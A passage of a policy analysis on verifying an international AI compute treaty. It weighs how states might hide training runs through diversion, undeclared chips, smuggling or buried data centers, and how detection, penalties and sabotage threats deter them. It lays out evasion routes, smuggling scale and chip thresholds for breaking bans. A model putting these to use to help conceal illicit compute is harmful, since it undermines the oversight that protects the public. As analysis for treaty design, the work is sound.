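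Finding the building would depend on other evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim that the world has 10,000 to 30,000 data centers drawing more than 0.1 MW, the power of about 100 H100s. Millions of ordinary commercial customers use that much power. A building with 10,000 chips would be much easier to pick out than one with 1,000 because of the cooling equipment it needs.

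### Does cheating move to the weakest route?

A state that wants to cheat will look for the easiest way, so the price of cheating is set by the cheapest route left open:

> price of cheating = the lowest of: diversion, undeclared chips in ordinary buildings, a purpose-built hidden site

If an agreement made diversion ten times as expensive and did nothing else, the cost of hiding computing would rise no higher than the cost of using ordinary buildings.

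Nuclear inspections followed this pattern. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) says inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty originally concentrated on declared facilities. Inspectors measured nuclear material, checked building layouts and kept equipment under surveillance, but they repeatedly failed to detect undeclared sites. Iraq came close to building a weapon while inspectors were visiting its declared facilities.

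Still, other states discovered the secret programs, or the governments running them abandoned them, before any produced a weapon. Governments responded to Iraq's program by giving inspectors stronger powers, including easier access to suspicious sites. Baker finds no known major failure of the strongest version of the system, but he knows of only a few serious attempts to cheat the strongest systems of this kind.

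AI proposals may be repeating the original mistake by focusing more on monitored sites than on hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten list 15 kinds of measures for monitored sites, 11 for tracking new chips and 8 for finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing needed for a violation falls. They still don't recommend putting most research into that search, because progress may be easier on monitoring sites and tracking new chips.

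The main reply to the weakest-route argument is that every route needs chips, which inspectors can count. A monitored site has a list of its chips, so diversion shows up as unexplained time on those chips. A hidden site or an ordinary building needs chips that aren't on any list, which leaves a gap between the number made and the number declared. Moving chips from a monitored site to a hidden one would leave a gap at the monitored site. A state would therefore have to set aside most of its hidden stock before the agreement began, because it could add little afterwards.

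New chips are the easiest to count. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the world's most advanced logic chips and does most of the advanced packaging for AI chips. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a secret factory can't make frontier AI chips today, and that governments could stop production altogether if tracking failed.

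Existing chips are harder to account for, since about a million may still be untraced. How much this matters depends on the limit the agreement sets. To reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, China would need to hide about 330,000 H100-equivalents, or 12 percent of its estimated stock, and even a rough count should reveal a gap that large. To reach 10²⁵ in the same time, it would need 3,300, or about 0.1 percent. To break a ban at 10²⁴, it would need 330, and no count of existing chips is close to accurate enough to show that they were missing.

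Counting chips also doesn't stop a breakout, in which a state expels its inspectors and uses chips that have already been counted. The count only helps the other parties judge how quickly they need to respond.

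## Do the penalties deter great powers, or only smaller states?

The rule for deterring diversion weighs the chance and cost of getting caught against the expected gain. A hidden site also costs money whether or not anybody finds it, so the condition needs another term:

> cheating doesn't pay if: (chance of detection × cost of getting caught) + cost of the site > chance of secrecy × value of success

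The concealment penalty affects this condition in two ways. It makes the site more expensive, and the extra construction time gives other states longer to find it, which makes punishment more likely and success less likely.

Suppose a government values a successful secret training run at $100 billion and expects getting caught to cost it $80 billion. Both figures are invented, but they show why the delay caused by hiding matters more than the added expense. With a 30 percent chance of discovery each year, if hiding the site added no expense or delay, the state would have a 53 percent chance of finishing its first run in secret and would come out $12 billion ahead on average. The extra $1.6 billion for hiding lowers that gain to $10 billion. The extra 13 months cut the chance of secrecy to 36 percent and turn the gain into an average loss of $20 billion.

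In this example, the delay does about 19 times as much harm as the extra spending. The two would do equal harm only to a government whose possible gain and loss added up to about $10 billion, and a government with so little at stake wouldn't spend $5.4 billion on the site.

The chance of discovery matters even more. The table uses the same $100 billion gain and the same 34 months to build the site and finish one run.

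| Yearly chance of discovery | Chance that others find the site in time | Loss needed to make cheating a bad bet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | $264 billion |
| 30% | 64% | $48 billion |
| 50% | 86% | $10 billion |

### What the money means to different states

SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that tracks military spending, gives budgets for most of the states that might consider a hidden site. The table compares these budgets with the middle estimate for the example site.

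| State | Military spending in 2025 | Extra cost of hiding ($1.6 billion) as a share | Whole hidden site ($5.4 billion) as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $954 billion | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| China | $336 billion | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Russia | $190 billion | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| Saudi Arabia | $83 billion | 2% | 6.5% |
| Pakistan | $11.9 billion | 13% | 45% |
| Iran | $7.4 billion | 22% | 73% |

The United States and China could pay for the site without much trouble. In 2025 the United States allocated $13.9 billion to Virginia-class submarines, more than twice the price of the whole hidden site. Even the 1,000 MW version, at about $36 billion, would take 4 percent of one year's American military spending or 11 percent of China's, and the builders would spread the cost over several years.

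Some governments could also hide the spending. SIPRI finds that a category called "classified residual" made up about 79 percent of Russia's national defense budget in 2025, so a few billion dollars more would be hard to notice.

The site would cost Iran about a quarter of its military budget in each of three years. Cheap Iranian labor would lower the cost of digging, but Iran would have to buy the chips with foreign currency, probably at smugglers' prices. Epoch AI notes that smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which would add $1 billion to $1.9 billion. At the upper end, the whole site would cost as much as Iran spends on its armed forces in a year.

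### Skills, secrecy and chips

Money is only one of the things a state needs. The comparison below is a set of rough judgments.

| | United States and China | Rich states without a chip industry, such as Saudi Arabia | Poor or sanctioned states, such as Iran and North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digging | Their own companies and machines | Mostly foreign contractors | Their own crews, with long practice |
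| Off-grid power | Their own engines and reactors | Plenty of gas, but imported engines | Gas in Iran, very little fuel in North Korea |
| Keeping insiders quiet | Large military sites with cleared staff | Hard, with many foreign workers | Easier, through fear and isolation |
| Attention from foreign intelligence | Very high | Moderate | Very high |
| Chips | Large stocks at home | Imports with known owners | Smuggling |

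The difficulty of building underground rules out fewer states than one might expect. Iran and North Korea have both built large halls inside mountains, and a rich state can hire a company to build one. But hiring foreigners makes the secret harder to keep, because the workers go home and their employers answer to other governments.

Russia is the clearest example of a state that has almost everything needed for a hidden site except chips. It can afford the site, has big rivers, knows how to build small nuclear power plants, and once ran three reactors under a mountain at Krasnoyarsk-26. But no Russian company makes AI chips in the H100's class, so Russia would have to smuggle in 100,000 H100-equivalents despite sanctions that already cover them.

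### Who can get 100,000 chips

China can make its own AI chips, though far fewer than the United States can get. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. They estimate that each Huawei chip will be about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's best, so Huawei would produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030, mainly because export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China.

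Other estimates put Huawei even further behind. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith 2026), US Senate testimony in favor of stricter export controls, cites an IFP estimate equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, about 1 to 2 percent of the 6.89 million for the United States. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which also argues for export controls, estimates 4 percent for 2026 and 2 percent for 2027, using deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's factories.

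Even so, Huawei makes enough chips for a hidden site. Somala and Bye rate its 2026 flagship chip at half an H100, so 1.5 million of them would equal 750,000 H100s. The example site would then take seven weeks' production, or between two and six months' on IFP's figures.

Chinese companies would notice the loss because they already want more chips than they can get. Inc. Russia reports that Huawei has raised the price of one of its newest chips by 60 percent, and that DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 of them in a single data center in Inner Mongolia. If these chips are also worth half an H100 each, that data center will have about 80,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as the example site. Inc. Russia also reports that leading Chinese developers still train their models on Nvidia chips and use Chinese chips mainly to run them, so a hidden site filled with Huawei chips might train models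 less well than its rated speed suggests.

China could also hide only part of its existing stock. ChinaTalk estimates the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but Chinese companies rent about 1 million of those in data centers abroad, where the government can't move them into a cavern. The other 1.8 million or so are in China, with roughly 900,000 from Chinese factories, 460,000 imported legally and 450,000 smuggled. The example site would take 5 or 6 percent of this domestic stock, and a site that could match GPT-6 Astra's run in 100 days would take 18 percent. Nvidia wouldn't service a large cluster of smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk considers it unclear how well other engineers could repair them.

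Most other states have to import all their chips. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) describes an American rule that would have capped many countries, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, at about 50,000 H100s each between 2025 and 2027. That is half of what the example site needs, and those chips would also have had to cover all the country's legal uses. But Feith says the Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, so a rich state can now buy more. Those purchases are legal and recorded, so the chips are easy to count later.

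Smuggling on the necessary scale is possible, at least for China. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI counts as about 141,000 H100-equivalents. This single scheme may have moved more computing than the example site holds. However, the prosecutors explicitly claim only that $510 million worth reached China.

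A smaller state would find this much harder. In 2024, reporters found more than 70 sellers in China's market for smuggled chips, and one described typical orders of 200 to 300 chips. Filling the example site with orders of that size would take 330 to 500 purchases. Larger deals attract attention. Epoch AI's central guess is that a quarter of smuggled computing is discovered. If a state bought its chips through ten separate schemes, each with a one-in-four chance of exposure, the chance that all ten stayed secret would be only 6 percent.

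Smuggling also leaves discrepancies in public trade records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. An exposed shipment would give other states a reason to look for a hidden site, though it wouldn't reveal where the site was.

The chance to buy chips before an agreement helps China and rich importers far more than Iran or North Korea, which already face export controls. Sanctioned states find it no easier to buy chips before an agreement than after it.

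### What nuclear programs suggest

States that wanted nuclear weapons faced a similar choice, and several poor ones accepted the penalties. Pakistan began its program in 1972, lost most of its American aid in 1979 because of it, and tested its first bombs in 1998. North Korea went through a famine in the 1990s, tested its first bomb in 2006, and tested five more by 2017 while under UN sanctions. Neither government saw these hardships as a reason to stop, probably because both thought the bomb would protect them from attack.

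Other states gave up their nuclear programs. Libya bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, but had trouble using them. It abandoned its program in December 2003, two months after Western governments stopped a ship bringing it parts. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them around 1990, as the wars on its borders were ending and the government prepared to give up white rule. Money seems to have been a minor reason in both cases. Libya wanted sanctions lifted, and South Africa no longer saw a threat that the bombs could counter.

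Iran has gone decades without building a bomb, and it has suffered heavy penalties. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years. By then the United States and Israel had attacked its nuclear sites in two wars.

These cases suggest that cost and sanctions don't stop a government that thinks its survival is at stake. The evidence is limited because governments that were deterred from starting left little record.

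AI chips are harder to make than bomb materials, which helps inspectors. Khan copied the centrifuges of a Dutch company whose supplier he had worked for, and Pakistan then learned to build thousands of its own. No poor state could do the same with AI chips, because even China, with a large chip industry, is years behind. A poor state would depend, as Libya did, on suppliers that others can find and stop.

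A small state may also gain less from a hidden data center than from another nuclear bomb. A few bombs protect a weak state for decades, while a secretly trained model loses its edge once rivals train better ones.

### Burial as protection from attack

A government could have a reason to bury a data center even if it told everyone where the site was, because rock protects against bombs and other states might attack the site during a war or to stop a training run.

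In the middle case, digging and installing the equipment underground together add 11 percent to the price of an open site. A state that declared the site could connect it to the grid and leave the cooling plant outside, and would not need to store chips for years. Full protection against heavy weapons would cost far more, if Cheyenne Mountain is a guide.

Burying Iran's Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain left the United States as the only country able to reach its centrifuge hall with non-nuclear explosives. According to CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*, Israel controlled the air in June 2025 but had no bombs that could reach the plant. The United States dropped 12 of its heaviest penetrating bombs there, and no other country has both that bomb and an aircraft that can deliver it. *US Strikes on Iran* (2025), from the Russian research organization PIR Center, reports that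 the whole operation used more than 125 aircraft, including seven B-2 bombers.

Building the plant underground did not save it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) researchers found satellite evidence that the bombs had broken through the surface and sealed important entrances. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said within days that the centrifuges had stopped (Ynet, *IAEA chief*), but a leaked American intelligence report suggested far less damage. Outsiders couldn't check, and a satellite analyst told ThePrint that the hall was too deep for images to show its condition. David Albright, a former inspector, thought it was "probably toast". More than a year later, Grossi told the Security Council that his agency had seen no attempt to repair any of the damaged sites, according to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*.

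A data center built deeper than Fordow would be better protected. Histories usually put Fordow at 80 to 90 m below the surface, less than half the depth of the Soviet site Krasnoyarsk-26. Ordinary bombs probably could not reach a hall as deep as Krasnoyarsk-26.

A deeper hall wouldn't fully protect the example data center, because the site must constantly exchange fuel, air, water and heat with the outside. An attacker could hit the gas pipeline, exhaust shaft, water pipes or tunnel entrance with much smaller weapons, and the computers would have to stop within minutes. Enrichment plants share some of this weakness. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Post Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes* notes that a sudden loss of power could have damaged centrifuges in an underground hall, apart from any damage the bombs did. Chips tolerate a power cut better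 than spinning centrifuges do, so the state would probably still have its $2.6 billion of hardware. It could resume training once it had repaired the connections, unless the attacker struck again.

Burial would therefore protect the chips better than it would protect the training run. That may be enough for a state that fears losing hardware it can't replace, but it is less useful to one that has to finish a run before a deadline.

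Attacks can also make inspection harder. Hürriyet Daily News reports that since June 2025 the IAEA has had no access to Iran's nuclear facilities except the Bushehr power plant, and that it can't account for about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and has never let inspectors in. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is. States that bombed a suspected AI site might likewise lose the inspections they needed to find others.

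### Would rivals sabotage a hidden site?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states will use sabotage to hold one another back. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) summarize the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They write that a superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before it let the rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. The sabotage could range from quietly corrupting a training run to destroying the data center. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

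If MAIM's proponents are right, a cheating state that is caught loses its site as well as its reputation, and the deterrence condition is easier to meet. But the threat of sabotage works only if rivals can monitor progress in AI and interrupt it in time, which MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies as a main assumption of the idea. A hidden site in a mountain is the hardest kind to find and to damage. The paper on MAIM recommends that states make their data centers more transparent and keep them away from cities, roughly the opposite of what a cheating state would do.

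Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts that such threats would keep rivals in check. He and others also argue that powerful states may lack the foresight to act against a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja answer, in AI Frontiers, that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals and prepare attacks on their technology, even when little is at stake. Their answer is persuasive for known data centers. Spies would first have to find a hidden one, and a single site that trains one model doesn't need an internet connection that attackers could use. Isolation isn't complete protection, since the Stuxnet virus damaged centrifuges at Natanz around 2010 although the plant was not connected to the internet.

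Fear of retaliation also protects some states more than others. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran in 2025 and 2026. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons, and nobody has openly bombed the weapons plants of a country that did. Nuclear weapons don't rule out every attack, and Feith mentions a partial exception, the Ukrainian drones that struck Russia's strategic aircraft deep inside the country. But the United States would take a much larger risk by bombing a mountain facility in China than one in Iran.

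### The case that only detection deters great powers

The United States and China can each pay for a hidden site with less than 2 percent of a year's military spending, and both have the engineers and chips for it. Their nuclear weapons discourage an attack. The formal penalties would also be weak. Scher and colleagues propose sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of dangerous projects, but the council in charge would begin with only the United States and China as members. It is hard to imagine the council punishing either of them as it might punish Iran.

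On this view, the main penalty for getting caught is that the other power leaves the agreement and starts racing. If China cheated and the agreement collapsed, it would face a rival with 25 to 100 times its yearly output of AI computing, while the United States in the same position would be in a race it was already winning. This gap in chip supply would deter China more than the United States, even though the American government might find it harder to keep a large project quiet.

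This loss would deter neither country unless it expected to be found out. Raising the yearly chance of discovery from 10 to 30 percent would cut the loss needed for deterrence by four-fifths, while adding another $500 million to the price of a cavern would change little.

### The case that the hidden computing isn't worth the risk

The value of success may be much lower than $100 billion. The example site's first 100-day run would use a third as much computing as training GPT-6 Astra did. Unless training methods improved in the meantime, the state would spend 34 months and $5.4 billion to get a model weaker than one companies were selling before the agreement. A larger site would do better, but it would need more chips and run a greater risk of discovery.

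At a 30 percent yearly chance of discovery, the site would have to be worth at least $15 billion to its builders even if they faced no penalty for getting caught. With any serious punishment, the figure rises quickly. A government that believed the AI Futures Project's estimate of more than a decade to an intelligence explosion would have little reason to risk the whole agreement for one underground site.

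The weak point of this argument is that governments act on what they believe a secret lead is worth. The claim behind MAIM, that a lead in AI could bring lasting dominance, makes rivals more willing to attack, but it also makes cheating look more valuable. Better training methods would actually make cheating more valuable, because after two years of progress the hidden site might match Astra within weeks.

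The second argument now seems stronger for a site of 100,000 chips, but the first will grow stronger if methods keep improving while the agreement lasts. A great power might also hide a smaller site and use it only to improve a model it already has.

For smaller states, the answer depends mostly on where the agreement sets its limit. Nearly all of them would be unable to break a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP because they couldn't get the chips. But they could break a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP in five weeks with a thousand H100s, which would cost about $38 million including their building and power supply. That is 0.5 percent of Iran's military budget, the same share of China's that hiding the full-size site would cost. A few orders from a smuggler would supply the chips.
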